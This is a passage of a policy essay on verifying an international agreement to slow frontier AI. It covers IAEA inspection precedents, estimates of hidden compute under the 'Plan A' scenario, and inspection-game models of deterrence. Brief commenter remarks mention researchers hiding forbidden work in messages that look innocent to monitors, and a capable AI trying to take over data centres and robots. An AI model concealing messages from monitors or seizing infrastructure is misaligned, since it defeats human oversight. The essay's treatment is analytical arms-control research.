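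A country that accepts the protocol has to declare more, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment and research that uses no nuclear material. The IAEA can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. It can also ask to take environmental samples almost anywhere in the country, such as by wiping a cloth over a surface to pick up particles of uranium. If the country can't provide access to a location, it must try to satisfy the inspectors in another way, such as by letting them take samples nearby.

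These wider declarations make a secret plant harder to hide. A government that hides an enrichment plant must also hide the factory that makes the plant's machines, or falsify that factory's accounts. An AI agreement could similarly cover chip-packaging plants, server factories and large data centres that supposedly hold no AI chips. Anyone hiding AI chips would then have to keep several related declarations consistent.

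The protocol has a good record so far, but few states have tested it. Baker found no known case of a state secretly building or running a plant to make bomb material while the protocol applied to it. In Iran, inspectors used it to sample three suspected sites and found uranium particles at all of them, which Iran struggled to explain. The lack of other cases may mean the protocol deters cheating, or that the states that accept it had no plans to cheat.

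Joining the protocol is also voluntary, and checking that declarations are complete is slow even in countries that cooperate. In 2021 the protocol was in force alongside a full inspection agreement in 132 states, and the IAEA was still working out whether 60 of them had undeclared material or activities.

### Sharing evidence without exposing its source

An intelligence agency that tells inspectors where to look may reveal how it found out. Sharing satellite images can reduce this problem, as it did in North Korea's case. In February 1993 the IAEA showed its board satellite images of the suspected waste area there. According to an oral history recorded by PNNL, the images showed the site first in the open and later under earth and trees, so board members could see the change for themselves. The United States revealed something about the quality of its satellites but put no informant at risk.

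The images were also only part of the IAEA's case. The agency's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993) records North Korea's complaint that it had acted on "false information from the third country". The IAEA could reply that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration. Baker argues that the agency couldn't credibly accuse a state on another government's tip alone. Inspectors can use a tip to decide where to look, but they then need evidence of their own.

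Chip inspectors could apply this in several ways. If satellite images drew their attention to a data centre, they could buy and publish a commercial photograph of it instead of the original images. If a person tipped them off, they could visit that data centre and nine others chosen at random in the same region, so that the host couldn't tell which visit the tip had caused. They could also ask for the power and delivery records of every site in the region before naming any of them, and a false answer would be evidence they could make public.

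Cooperation with intelligence agencies can also damage an inspectorate. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the UN's inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The reports supported Iraq's complaint that the inspectors were spies. Governments should therefore give inspectors information without receiving private briefings in return.

A yearly limit on inspection requests would also discourage false tips, because a request wasted on one could not be used elsewhere. American and Russian missile treaties set quotas of 10 to 28 inspections a year.

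### From plutonium to chips

Finding an undeclared chip site would be weaker evidence of deliberate cheating than finding an undeclared plutonium site. States generally have no peaceful reason to hide a nuclear plant, but under MIRI's 16-chip threshold, an undeclared site might be a few servers that a university forgot to register. An undeclared hall with 8,000 chips would be much harder to explain as a mistake. A higher threshold would make each discovery stronger evidence of cheating, but it would let small sites go unregistered.

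A false declaration is weaker evidence that a government meant to deceive when private companies own what is being declared. A government knows how many nuclear missiles it has because its own forces keep them, but it may not know how many AI chips its companies have bought or smuggled. Baker points out that private ownership is not a new problem, since nuclear inspectors also deal with private energy companies, but AI chips have far more owners than plutonium does.

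Stocks of chips also change much faster than stocks of nuclear material. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so a sample from North Korea's waste could still contradict its 1992 declaration. The owner of an AI chip can legitimately scrap it after a few years, which destroys much of the evidence of where it has been. Annual declarations suit nuclear material because stocks change slowly, but for chips they would quickly go out of date.

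The biggest disadvantage for AI inspectors, compared with nuclear inspectors, is the lack of physical traces. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find on a wall or floor, but a rack of chips leaves no such evidence once it is removed. Baker found no obvious equivalent for AI. The traces in published model weights come closest, and re-running declared training resembles the sampling in North Korea, but neither would help inspectors find a covert project that publishes and declares nothing. Inspectors could make up for some of this disadvantage by putting more effort into factory and sales records, because very few companies make advanced chips, while uranium mines and nuclear plants are spread across many countries.

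Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the main problems of verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no worse than those states managed in nuclear arms control. His argument assumes that engineers can build affordable checks into AI chips without exposing secrets. As of 2026, the prototypes are still small. He also recommends starting with an incomplete system that members can easily strengthen, because the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones.

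About 25 years passed between the first NPT inspection agreements and the Additional Protocol, and an AI agreement is unlikely to have that long. Its founding text should include the right to visit undeclared sites, even if inspectors begin with only a simple register of chips. If members had to ratify that right separately later, some would probably refuse, as many have with the Additional Protocol.

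## How much computing power could stay hidden

Records, intelligence and inspections together are unlikely to find every chip, so a slowdown has to be safe even if some compute stays hidden. The most detailed public estimate of how much could stay hidden comes from Plan A, a year-by-year scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends this future but doesn't predict it. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Companies publish all their AI research, dozens of them catch up with the leaders, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in about 2030 or 2031.

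Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal. Plan A assumes that each side will cheat if it can, so it estimates how many chips a cheating government could hide and how much AI progress it could make with them.

### The 98.5% estimate

The best-known figure comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario. He reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group expects the two governments to find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and the governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. New chips would go straight from factories to licensed sites, with auditors from both countries watching.

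AI Futures Project estimates with 80% confidence that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute. A reader quoted this estimate from the supplement on covert projects in a comment on *Plan A*, the group's post about further research. It assumes that China starts a year before the deal and does it competently, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently but gets no "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. An 80% range normally leaves a 10% chance of a higher value, so Alexander's 1.5% is close to the pessimistic end. The reader gave the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is roughly 0.75% of the about 200 million that exist worldwide at the start of 2029 in the scenario.

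The assumed head start of one year may be too short. Company heads and governments were already discussing a slowdown in 2026, and a government that expected a deal in 2029 could have begun buying chips through front companies long before 2028.

The percentage also depends on whose chips are in the total. Alexander later writes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under audit, which is a much stronger claim than tracing 98.5% of the world's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent through the cloud, and cites a world total of 20 million. China would be hiding 300,000 H100-equivalents, or 11% of its supply, if it hid 1.5% of the world's chips, but only 42,000 if it hid 1.5% of its own.

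American analysts couldn't find 300,000 missing chips by comparing national totals, because estimates of China's supply are too uncertain. ChinaTalk's 90% range runs from 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

Governments are also a long way from tracing 98.5% today. The 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling to China are about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and the American government doesn't know where most of them are. Under Plan A, the American government would have inspectors in China and access to more sales records. The same 660,000 would be only 0.33% of the 200 million chips in the 2029 scenario, so much of the improvement in the share traced would come from growth in the total rather than from finding smuggled chips.

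### From a percentage to a number of operations

At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP a year. If 1.5% of the world's chips stay hidden, their yearly capacity depends on the size of the world's stock:

| World stock, in H100-equivalents | Hidden chips | FLOP per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million, the total ChinaTalk cites | 300,000 | 3.8 × 10^27 |
| 45 million, a rough figure for the end of 2026 | 675,000 | 8.5 × 10^27 |
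| 200 million, Plan A's figure for the start of 2029 | 3 million | 3.8 × 10^28 |

The middle row starts with about 22 million at the end of 2025 and adds the 23 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. This total leaves out what other companies make in 2026, so it is probably too low.

Even the smallest of these stocks could train a very large model. Outsiders estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and training xAI's Grok 4 (2025) took about 5 × 10^26. With 300,000 hidden chips, a violator could repeat Grok 4's training seven times a year, or break a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP every ten days. The largest runs of 2026 probably used more compute than Grok 4's, and a developer also needs a lot of compute for experiments before a final run. But a hidden 1.5% would be more than enough to match the frontier models of a year or two earlier.

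The owners of the declared chips would still have 66 times as much compute. That ratio matters if the two sides are racing. But if a model is dangerous in itself, for instance because it can design a biological weapon, the violator only needs enough chips to train and run it, however many chips others have declared.

A reader of the post on further research made an extreme version of this argument. The median hidden stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents can perform at least 1.5 × 10^21 operations per second, and the reader assumed that a human brain needs 10^15. A covert project could then run more than a million simulated minds at human speed, and could educate them much faster than real time. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude, and nobody knows how to write the software, but the reader was right to ask about the absolute amount of hidden compute.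 AI Futures Project replied that algorithms spread to covert projects but compute doesn't. That is a reason to expect a covert project to fall behind, but it doesn't show that a million or more hidden chips are too few to be dangerous.

### Whether a hidden project could keep up

Alexander reports that a covert project with the hidden 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. One branch of the scenario follows such a project, run by China. In the online discussion, a reader worked out that the Chinese project would match top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044. Open companies would have been only a year from superintelligence when the pause began, and the reader couldn't see why that last year of work should take the covert project more than ten years.

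AI Futures Project answered that compute is a key driver of progress and that the covert project has very little of it. In that branch, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide. Companies use roughly half of the worldwide total for AI research and development.

The group has also published its best guess at how much a shortage of compute slows the work. With a tenth of the compute, AI systems would take six times as long to go through the final, self-accelerating stage of AI research (80% range: 3.5 to 8 times). If the same relationship holds for larger and smaller gaps, then:

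slowdown = 6^(log10 of the compute ratio)

Suppose the leading company would have used 20 million chips for research and finished this stage in one year. A covert project with 500,000 has a fortieth of that. The logarithm of 40 is 1.6, and 6^1.6 is about 18, so the project needs about 18 years. The result changes a lot with the number of hidden chips:

| Hidden chips | Share of 200 million | Years needed | Years at 3.5 to 8 times slower |
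|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 36 | 12–64 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 18 | 7–28 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 7.5 | 4–10 |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 4.6 | 3–6 |

The project in the scenario's branch takes about 14 years, which fits the second row. But 500,000 chips is only a third of the group's median estimate. With the median number of chips, the project would finish around 2037, three years before the scenario's open companies build superintelligence. With 3 million chips, the full 1.5%, it would take about four years.

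These times depend heavily on the assumption that the leader would have used 20 million chips. If it would have used all 100 million research chips, a project with 1.5 million would need 26 years and one with 3 million about 15. Those figures are much closer to what Alexander reports. No single company would have had all those chips, though companies that publish their results learn from one another. The group says most of its uncertainty about the slowdown comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

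When a reader brought up the median, the group pointed out that the 1.5 million is "before accounting for detection". A project that size would be hard to hide because it would need 1.2 gigawatts, even if its chips were as efficient as Nvidia's Blackwells, which draw about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent with cooling. At the same efficiency, a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need 400 megawatts, or 50 sites of 8 megawatts each. The claim that a covert project would take more than a decade therefore depends heavily on intelligence agencies finding the larger projects.

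A slow project also has to stay secret for longer. To have a 90% chance of catching the 18-year project before it finishes, the other side needs a 12% chance of discovering it each year, compared with 26% for the 7.5-year project. These figures assume the chance stays the same every year, but a project that has gone undiscovered for five years is probably well hidden, so the chance of discovering it in the sixth may be lower.

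### When the leaders stand still

Comparing compute alone makes the declared projects look further ahead than they would be, because the agreement limits how they can use their chips. Plan A sets a ceiling on AI capabilities, which both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, the declared companies stop at about the level of the most capable humans and spend years making AI safe. Any progress the covert project makes during those years narrows their lead. To overtake them, the covert project needs to pass a fixed ceiling, and the other country could use its declared chips to respond only if it lifted the ceiling in time.

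A reader asked whether the pause would use up the open companies' lead in this way. AI Futures Project said it wouldn't, because by 2040 both sides would have lie detectors that work on people and a way for AI systems to audit a site without revealing its secrets, which would make them very confident that no covert project existed. It said the other side would very likely find a project of that size even without these inventions, but it was less sure of that.

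In the same discussion, a member of the group gave lie detectors of this kind a two-thirds chance of appearing in the scenario and said they weren't essential to whether Plan A was a good idea. That is hard to reconcile with the first answer. If the detectors never arrive, a one-in-three chance by this estimate, the group has to rely on its less certain claim that ordinary intelligence would find the project. A government deciding whether to sign in 2029 couldn't count on either invention.

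Theft could shorten the covert project's work even more than a pause would. If its agents stole the weights of a leading model, the project could skip that model's training and use all its chips to run the model as a researcher. It could also try distillation, training its own model on a better model's answers. The group lists both among its open research questions. In the scenario, companies stay paused until the two governments agree that they can prevent theft, and resume in January 2030. The exact date isn't important to the plan, but the group says it is somewhat important that the governments can eventually agree.

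### Algorithms that everyone can read

Under Plan A, companies publish their algorithms and keep only the weights secret, so a covert project that hid its chips would still get nearly all the world's new methods.

Suppose training a dangerous model takes 4 × 10^28 FLOP with the methods available when a hidden project starts. With 500,000 chips, the project can perform 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP a year, so the training takes a little over six years. If published research steadily halves the requirement every year, the project finishes in about two and a half years. If regulators slowed this progress to half the pace, they would delay the project by about eleven months.

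AI Futures Project proposes letting open companies improve mainly by adding chips, while regulators restrict work on algorithms. Having to publish should also slow that work, because companies have less reason to pay for discoveries they must give to competitors. One critic thought this effect was overstated, since the first company to use a method still gains from it. Another reader quoted a podcast in which Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's authors, accepted that the slowing would have to come mostly from regulation.

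Some readers doubted that regulators could control algorithms. One doubted that such rules could slow progress by more than half, and had much more faith in governments' ability to control physical things such as chips and factories. In this critic's imagined scenario, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that makes its model "smoother" to use. American officials receive complaints that the model has also become more capable, but they have 200 staff and many other disputes to settle. By the time they act, companies in several countries have copied the method and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it.

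A more pessimistic critic expected someone to discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. A few thousand hidden chips might then be enough, and tracing 98.5% of all chips would be little help. He wanted to restrict publication, with security clearances for researchers and penalties for disclosure, but he also wanted China and the United States to have officials in each other's laboratories. Another commenter objected that both governments would then know the algorithm and could run it in secret. The critic accepted that this would still be very bad, but thought any delay was worth having.

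A covert project gains more from published research if new methods work at its scale. One commenter said that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute, either to discover a method or to benefit from it. If so, 500,000 chips may be too few to benefit from much of what the open companies publish. The group wants to encourage methods that work only at large scale, because these would help only legal projects, but it doesn't yet know how. It also didn't answer a reader who asked what would stop the covert project from developing the methods that regulators had forbidden to everyone else, which are the ones most likely to help it pass the ceiling.

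### New chips and ageing ones

A covert project can't easily replace its chips once auditors are in the factories. If 500,000 hidden chips are 0.25% of the world's stock in 2029 and the stock then grows fivefold, their share falls to 0.05%, but the project can still train any model it could before.

Faster growth can also increase the number of chips that inspectors leave unverified. A commenter quoted Plan A as aiming for 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of the compute. The remaining 0.1% would be 200,000 chips in a stock of 200 million, which is the low end of what the group thinks China could divert, and a million chips in a stock of a billion. The commenter was particularly worried that researchers could hide forbidden work in messages that looked innocent to the monitors, and noted that the plan doesn't estimate how much they could hide this way.

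To get new chips without these channels, a government would need its own secret factory. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. According to press reports that another commenter quoted, a Chinese team completed a prototype machine in 2025 but had not yet made a working chip with it, and the government's target was 2028. Factories can make less advanced chips without such a machine, as SMIC already does, but hiding a factory and its suppliers would be much harder than hiding a few thousand servers.

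Hidden chips also wear out. One critic argued that most GPUs fail after about five years, which would badly hurt a project that can't buy more. If 20% of the remaining chips fail each year, a stock of 500,000 falls to about 54,000 after ten years and does about 45% of the work it would have done without failures. If 10% fail each year, about 174,000 survive and the stock does about 65% of that work.

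The project's chips can never do more in total than five times their first year's work at the 20% rate, or ten times at the 10% rate. A project that would take ten years with all its chips working would therefore never finish at either rate, unless it found better algorithms or more chips. One that would take four years would need about seven at the 20% rate and about five at the 10% rate. The violator could reduce these losses by buying spares before the deal and storing them, or by running its chips at lower power to make them last. Many of the chips that companies retire still work, but are replaced because newer ones are cheaper to run. A covert project would have no newer chips to switch to, so it would keep using the old ones until they failed.

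Another commenter also expected hidden stocks to shrink for human reasons. Over time, new managers and staff join the project, and one of them might object to it or reveal it. Someone might sell chips to a buy-back programme, and foreign agencies have more time to search.

### Whether fewer declared chips would be safer

Plan A lets the declared stock of chips grow partly so that any hidden stock stays small by comparison. Tom Davidson, a critic whose argument the group repeats in its post, calls the extra chips "dry tinder". Limits on research keep companies from using them for that research, but if the agreement collapsed, companies could start almost at once, and progress might be faster than before the deal. To address this, Plan A would let each side destroy the other's chips if the deal fails.

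Some critics would rather limit the chips from the start. In one version, governments would let algorithms improve but tightly restrict the supply of compute. A commenter thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. AI Futures Project counts it among about five plans that compete with its own, and thinks it might be easier to enforce. A stricter version would destroy chip factories and many existing chips. Its proponent estimated that rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, so breaking the deal would not immediately restart a race.

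The drawback is that hidden chips would make up a larger share of a smaller total stock. If the world held its stock at 45 million chips, 660,000 hidden chips would be about 1.5% of it, compared with 0.33% if the stock were 200 million. The group argued that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A but might gain an advantage after a long shutdown. By 2040 its researchers could have made their algorithms 10 or even 100 times more efficient, while everyone else had stopped.

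The proponent of destroying factories was less afraid of a covert project. He put the chance that espionage would uncover it above 70%, and expected the other powers to bomb it. He argued that in a world with few computers and robots, even a very capable AI would have to build factories before it could build an army, and other countries would notice. Under Plan A, the same AI could try to take over some of the data centres and robots that the agreement had allowed companies to build. He also thought that governments frightened enough to destroy their own factories wouldn't want a covert project. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that each government could still gain power from an AI slightly stronger than the treaty allowed.

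Neither side has enough evidence to settle this. The group concedes that its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and that considerable uncertainty remains. Much of the disagreement comes from uncertainty about how many chips a state could keep hidden for years and how much it could do with them using other people's algorithms. Research could narrow the second uncertainty before any deal, for example by giving a team a small fixed stock of chips and all the published literature, then measuring how far it falls behind the leading companies.

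## Whether the cost of being caught deters a false declaration

A government that could hide chips for years might still declare them all because it feared the consequences of lying. For that fear to keep declarations honest, four things have to be true:

- the other side will probably discover the lie
- it will discover it before the liar has gained what it wanted
- it will then carry out the penalty
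- the penalty will cost the liar more than the lie could gain

The American strategist Fred Iklé questioned this reasoning before most arms control treaties existed. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND study, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection probably won't deter a government unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains from cheating.

### The deterrence condition

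Let G be the liar's gain if nobody finds out, L its loss if someone does, and p the chance of detection. If honesty is worth 0, the expected value of lying is:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

Lying fails to pay when this is negative, which means:

p > G / (G + L)

If the loss from being caught is 4 and the gain from lying undetected is 1, lying has a negative expected payoff whenever the chance of detection is above 20%. If the gain is 100 and the loss is still 4, the chance of detection has to exceed about 96%. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for arms control treaties in general.

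In the earlier example, satellites, insiders and financial records together had a 23% chance of exposing a careful violator within a year. Under the same condition, the loss from being caught would then have to be more than 3.3 times the gain to deter a false declaration.

Deterrence depends on the would-be liar's own estimate of p, the probability of being caught. If an intelligence agency can find 80% of hidden sites but keeps its methods so secret that rivals put the figure at 10%, it will deter few of them from lying, even though it will catch many of those who do.

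Honesty can also cost something. If an honest declaration costs h, lying fails to pay only when:

p > (G + h) / (G + L)

Avenhaus includes one drawback of declaring honestly, the risk of a false accusation. Suppose an honest country has a 25% chance of facing a false alarm that would lose it 2 units. Its expected loss from honesty, h, is then 0.5. If a false declaration gains 1 when undetected and loses 4 when caught, the detection chance needed to deter it rises from 20% without this risk to 30% with it. If h reaches 4, the required chance is 100%.

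A covert project becomes more valuable the longer it runs, so deterrence depends partly on how soon inspectors would find it. Avenhaus models a violation whose gain grows steadily until inspectors detect it. If the violator gains 2 units a year and the penalty is 4 units, it ends up worse off if caught after one year but better off if caught after three.

A project that aims at a decisive lead gets most of its gain at the end, so the other side has to discover it before it finishes. For a 96% chance of discovering it in time, the other side needs a 28% chance each year if the project takes ten years, and 55% if it takes four. For a 20% chance, the other side needs only about 2% a year over ten years, or 5% a year over four.

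### An inspector who responds

The deterrence condition treats p as fixed, but p depends on how often the other government inspects. Inspections are expensive and strain goodwill, and a government will make fewer of them if it thinks the other side is honest. Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when, according to Avenhaus, the US arms control agency commissioned the first serious work on it.

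*The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) sets out the basic game, in which drivers choose whether to speed and police choose whether to patrol. The same game applies to declaring chips. Suppose a country gains 1 if it lies and is not inspected, and loses 4 if inspectors find the lie. The inspecting side loses 1 each time it inspects and 10 if a lie goes undiscovered. An inspection always exposes any lie.

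Neither side can settle on one choice. If the inspectors always come, the country stays honest. If it stays honest, the inspections are a waste and the inspectors stop coming, so the country starts lying and the inspectors return. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides act at random with probabilities that leave the other side nothing to gain by changing its behaviour:

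chance of inspection = G / (G + L) = 1 / 5 = 20%

chance of lying = cost of an inspection / cost of an undiscovered lie = 1 / 10 = 10%

If the parties raise the penalty from 4 to 9, the chance of inspection falls to 10%, but the chance of lying stays at 10%. The heavier penalty at first makes the country lie less, so the inspectors cut back, and the country then lies as often as before. Tsebelis finds the same pattern for rewards. A benefit for honest countries, such as easier access to chips, would also lead to fewer inspections and leave lying unchanged. Cheaper inspections do reduce lying. If each one costs 0.5, the chance of lying falls to 5%.

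This result assumes that the size of the penalty makes no difference to the inspector. It does make a difference in Avenhaus's analysis of ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the operator keeps the fines. In equilibrium, the share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. If a check costs €1, 2.5% of passengers dodge the fare when the fine is €40, and 1.25% do when it is €80.

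Between states, sanctions for lying could make lying more likely, because they also hurt the country that imposes them. If acting on a discovered lie lowers the inspecting side's payoff by 5, that side gains only 5 from finding the lie instead of 10, and the equilibrium chance of lying doubles to 20%.

The evidence on whether people behave like this is mixed. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, got the same result from two more complicated models, and Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, notes that many field studies failed to find less crime where punishment was heavier. But Rauhut and Junker (2009) ran laboratory experiments and reached the conclusion in their title, *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. Governments can probably think further ahead than laboratory volunteers, but they would play this game only a few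 times, so they might never settle into the equilibrium.

### Binding the inspector in advance

An inspector can escape this equilibrium by committing to a fixed chance of inspection, whatever it comes to believe about the other side. In the example, suppose the inspector promises a 21% chance and the country believes it. A lie is then worth 0.79 × 1 − 0.21 × 4, or −0.05, so the country stays honest. Heavier penalties become useful again because they lower the chance of inspection needed to deter a lie. With a penalty of 9 instead of 4, a promise of 11% is enough.

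In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler analyzed arms control inspections in which the inspector commits in advance to inspecting at random with known odds. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2014) extends this idea to a series of inspections and compares the commitment to a roulette wheel that decides whether inspectors come, with odds the other side can verify. The promise is hard to keep because an inspector who expects honesty would rather save the money. The two countries in a slowdown agreement could pay for inspections several years ahead and have officials from both sides watch the draw.

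A fixed number of visits works less well. Suppose inspectors may make one visit a year, and a lie takes a month and can be detected only in that month. If the country gains 1 from an undetected lie and loses 4 from a detected one, von Stengel's formula gives the visit a one-in-sixteen chance of falling in each of the first eleven months and a five-in-sixteen chance of falling in December. The country stays honest until the visit and then lies safely, unless the visit comes in December and leaves no time for a lie.

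Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of visits instead. A separate 21% chance of a visit each month would mean about two and a half visits a year on average, and the country could never be sure that the year's last visit had passed. Under the annual quotas used in missile treaties, a country knows that no more visits will come that year once the quota is used up. This drawback matters less for a hidden data centre, which is easier to catch than a one-month lie because it will still be there next year.

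All these figures assume that an inspection exposes the lie. If only 40% of inspections reach the right building, the chance of inspection must be 50% to give a 20% chance of detection.

### What a lead could be worth

Some governments may think that winning an AI race is worth almost any penalty. Even a Lawfare essay that argues against such a race describes the possible prize as "absolute, unassailable military dominance" and warns that the runner-up could face annihilation in a war. A country with that dominance could also ignore any penalty the others had planned.

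Fear of coming second may threaten an agreement more than hope of winning does. A government that suspects its rival of cheating expects a loss from staying honest, rather than a payoff of 0. If it puts the chance that the rival has a covert project at 20% and the loss from being beaten by that project at 10, its expected loss from honesty, h, is 2. If lying brings a gain of 1 when undetected and a loss of 4 when caught, the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 20% to 60%. Evidence that reassures each government about the other therefore makes both less likely to lie.

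Most covert projects might fail, which would make the gain G smaller than the prize of 100. If a project has a 1% chance of winning the prize, G is 1 and the required detection chance is again 20%. The required detection chance rises to 56% if the project has a 5% chance of success, and to 71% if it has a 10% chance. Anything that makes a covert project less likely to succeed, such as keeping its stock of chips small, lowers the detection chance the agreement needs.

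The gain from a false declaration can also grow after a country has signed. AI Futures Project imagines companies publishing a breakthrough that lets AI learn on the job, which would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. If the breakthrough raised a hidden project's chance of success from 1% to 10%, a penalty that had deterred cheating would immediately become too weak. The parties would have to review their penalties and inspection rates as the technology changed.

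### After detection

The problem of enforcement is usually known by the title of Iklé's 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*, *After Detection – What?* According to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001), Iklé thought that a violator would ignore even a very high chance of detection if it expected to discourage, get around or absorb the reaction.

Iklé distinguished measures that restore the military situation from measures that punish the violator. If the injured country only restores the balance, the violator loses nothing by trying, which Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". L is then 0 in the deterrence condition, so the required detection chance is 100%.

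A country that punishes a violation has to make what Iklé called a "double sacrifice", spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race. He expected sanctions to be hard to sustain because the injured country may care more about its long-term policies than about an old violation. He also had little faith in world opinion because people soon forget violations.

The chance that anyone carries out the penalty therefore matters as much as its size. Suppose the violator keeps its gain unless the others act, and they act on one discovery in four. With G = 1 and L = 4, the required detection chance rises from 20% to 80%. If they act on fewer than one in five, even certain detection doesn't deter the violation.

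Roberts reviewed the forty years after Iklé's article and found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without a change of government. Countries that a violation didn't threaten had little interest in punishing it. For example, Middle Eastern governments did little about North Korea, and East Asian governments did little about Iraq. Some allies may also have found it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to join in penalties. But there were partial successes. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci, for instance, credited sanctions with helping bring about the 1994 deal with North Korea.

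Roberts was fairly hopeful about responding to violations by small states, because the major powers could act together. But the most likely violators of a slowdown agreement would be its two most powerful members, the United States and China. The UN Security Council could not order sanctions against either, because each has a veto.

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues relies on sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of forbidden AI development. These might work well against a small country. But the United States and China would each have to be ready to damage their own trade to sanction the other, and a threat by either to sabotage the other's data centres could start a war.

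If one side cheats, the other can also end the agreement. This threat is credible because carrying it out requires nobody's permission. It would do more to deter a government that expects an unrestricted race to end in disaster than one that expects to win. A government that expects to win would lose little if the agreement ended, and its covert project would give it a head start.

Plan A proposes a heavier threat, which AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Each side would keep its newest computers where the other could destroy them. The punishment would take effect quickly and wouldn't depend on a coalition. But it is far too drastic for a few thousand missing chips, and the country that carried it out would expect to lose its own chips in return.

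The threat to destroy the other side's chips also does the least damage to hidden ones. Suppose each side has 50 million declared chips and one of them has hidden another 500,000. The hidden chips are 0.5% of the total. If each side then destroys all the other's declared chips, nearly all the AI chips left in the two countries belong to the side that lied. The threat can deter a country from openly breaking the limits on declared chips, but it is a poor penalty for a false declaration unless the other side can find the hidden chips too.

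Smaller penalties for ordinary discrepancies would be easier to carry out and therefore more credible. The other side could demand more frequent visits, stop deliveries of new chips or require the violator to switch off three declared chips for every one it had hidden.

### Why an honest government might leave chips out

A government may not know how many chips its companies hold, so it can sign a false declaration without meaning to. The threat of a penalty can make it search harder, but can't deter it from declaring a false figure that it believes is true.

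Punishing honest mistakes also makes lying more attractive by comparison. Suppose half of all honest declarations omit some chips, and inspectors find these omissions as often as deliberate ones and punish them equally. With G = 1 and L = 4, the chance of detection needed to deter lying rises from 20% to 33%. If every honest declaration omitted some chips, an honest government would face the same penalties as a liar, so no rate of detection would deter lying.

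The parties therefore need to treat mistakes more leniently. They could ask each government to state what it found and how it searched. They could also judge an omission by its size and who knew about it.

Honest governments may also fear that a rival could use a full register, with the address of every important data centre, to plan sabotage or an air strike. The largest sites are already visible from space, so declaring them reveals little. The risk is greater for small sites and those that do military work.

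A state could reduce this risk by handing over a sealed list. It would give inspectors the national total and a hash of the entry for each site, and reveal an entry only when inspectors drew it at random or asked about that location. If inspectors found a data centre and the state couldn't produce a matching entry, the site would count as undeclared. The state would have to add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it, or a rival could hash likely addresses until one matched. Sealed entries make it harder to compare the whole list with satellite images, so inspectors would have to draw more entries.

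This conflicts with Plan A, which requires each side to know where the other's chips are so that it can threaten them. A government might accept that threat to chips that serve customers but not to chips that support its armed forces.

### Amnesty and corrections

Owners of smuggled chips have a more personal reason not to declare them, since they would be incriminating themselves. A Chinese company that listed 2,000 smuggled Blackwells might lose them, and American prosecutors could use the serial numbers to trace the sellers.

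Suppose a company has undeclared chips worth $140 million, and declaring them would lead to confiscation and $60 million in other losses. Hiding them costs nothing if nobody finds them and $400 million if someone does. The company does better by declaring only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 50%. With an amnesty, it keeps the chips and pays perhaps $20 million for monitoring, so declaring is better if it thinks the chance is above 5%.

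An amnesty would have to come from both governments. Beijing could promise not to punish its companies, but only Washington could promise not to sanction them or use the register to prosecute their suppliers. American officials might resist forgiving people who broke export controls, but in return they would learn where several hundred thousand chips are, if estimates of smuggling are roughly right.

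If smugglers expect an amnesty, they will buy as many chips as they can before it starts. The parties could limit this by covering only chips that reached their owner before a cutoff date earlier than the announcement. They should also offer the amnesty only once, because a company that expects another will wait for it.

Governments need something similar for ordinary errors, since nobody will get a first register right. An agreement could allow corrections without penalty for the first six months. After that, a government should escape punishment only if it corrects the record before inspectors ask about the site. Otherwise it could hide chips, wait for inspectors to ask, and then claim to have just found them. If half of liars got enough warning to correct the record without penalty, inspectors would need a 40% chance of detection to deter lying as well as a 20% chance would if none did.

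Large corrections should lead to extra inspections, even when they bring no penalty. Syria amended its declaration of chemical weapons 20 times and was still hiding munitions.

### Which way the lie goes

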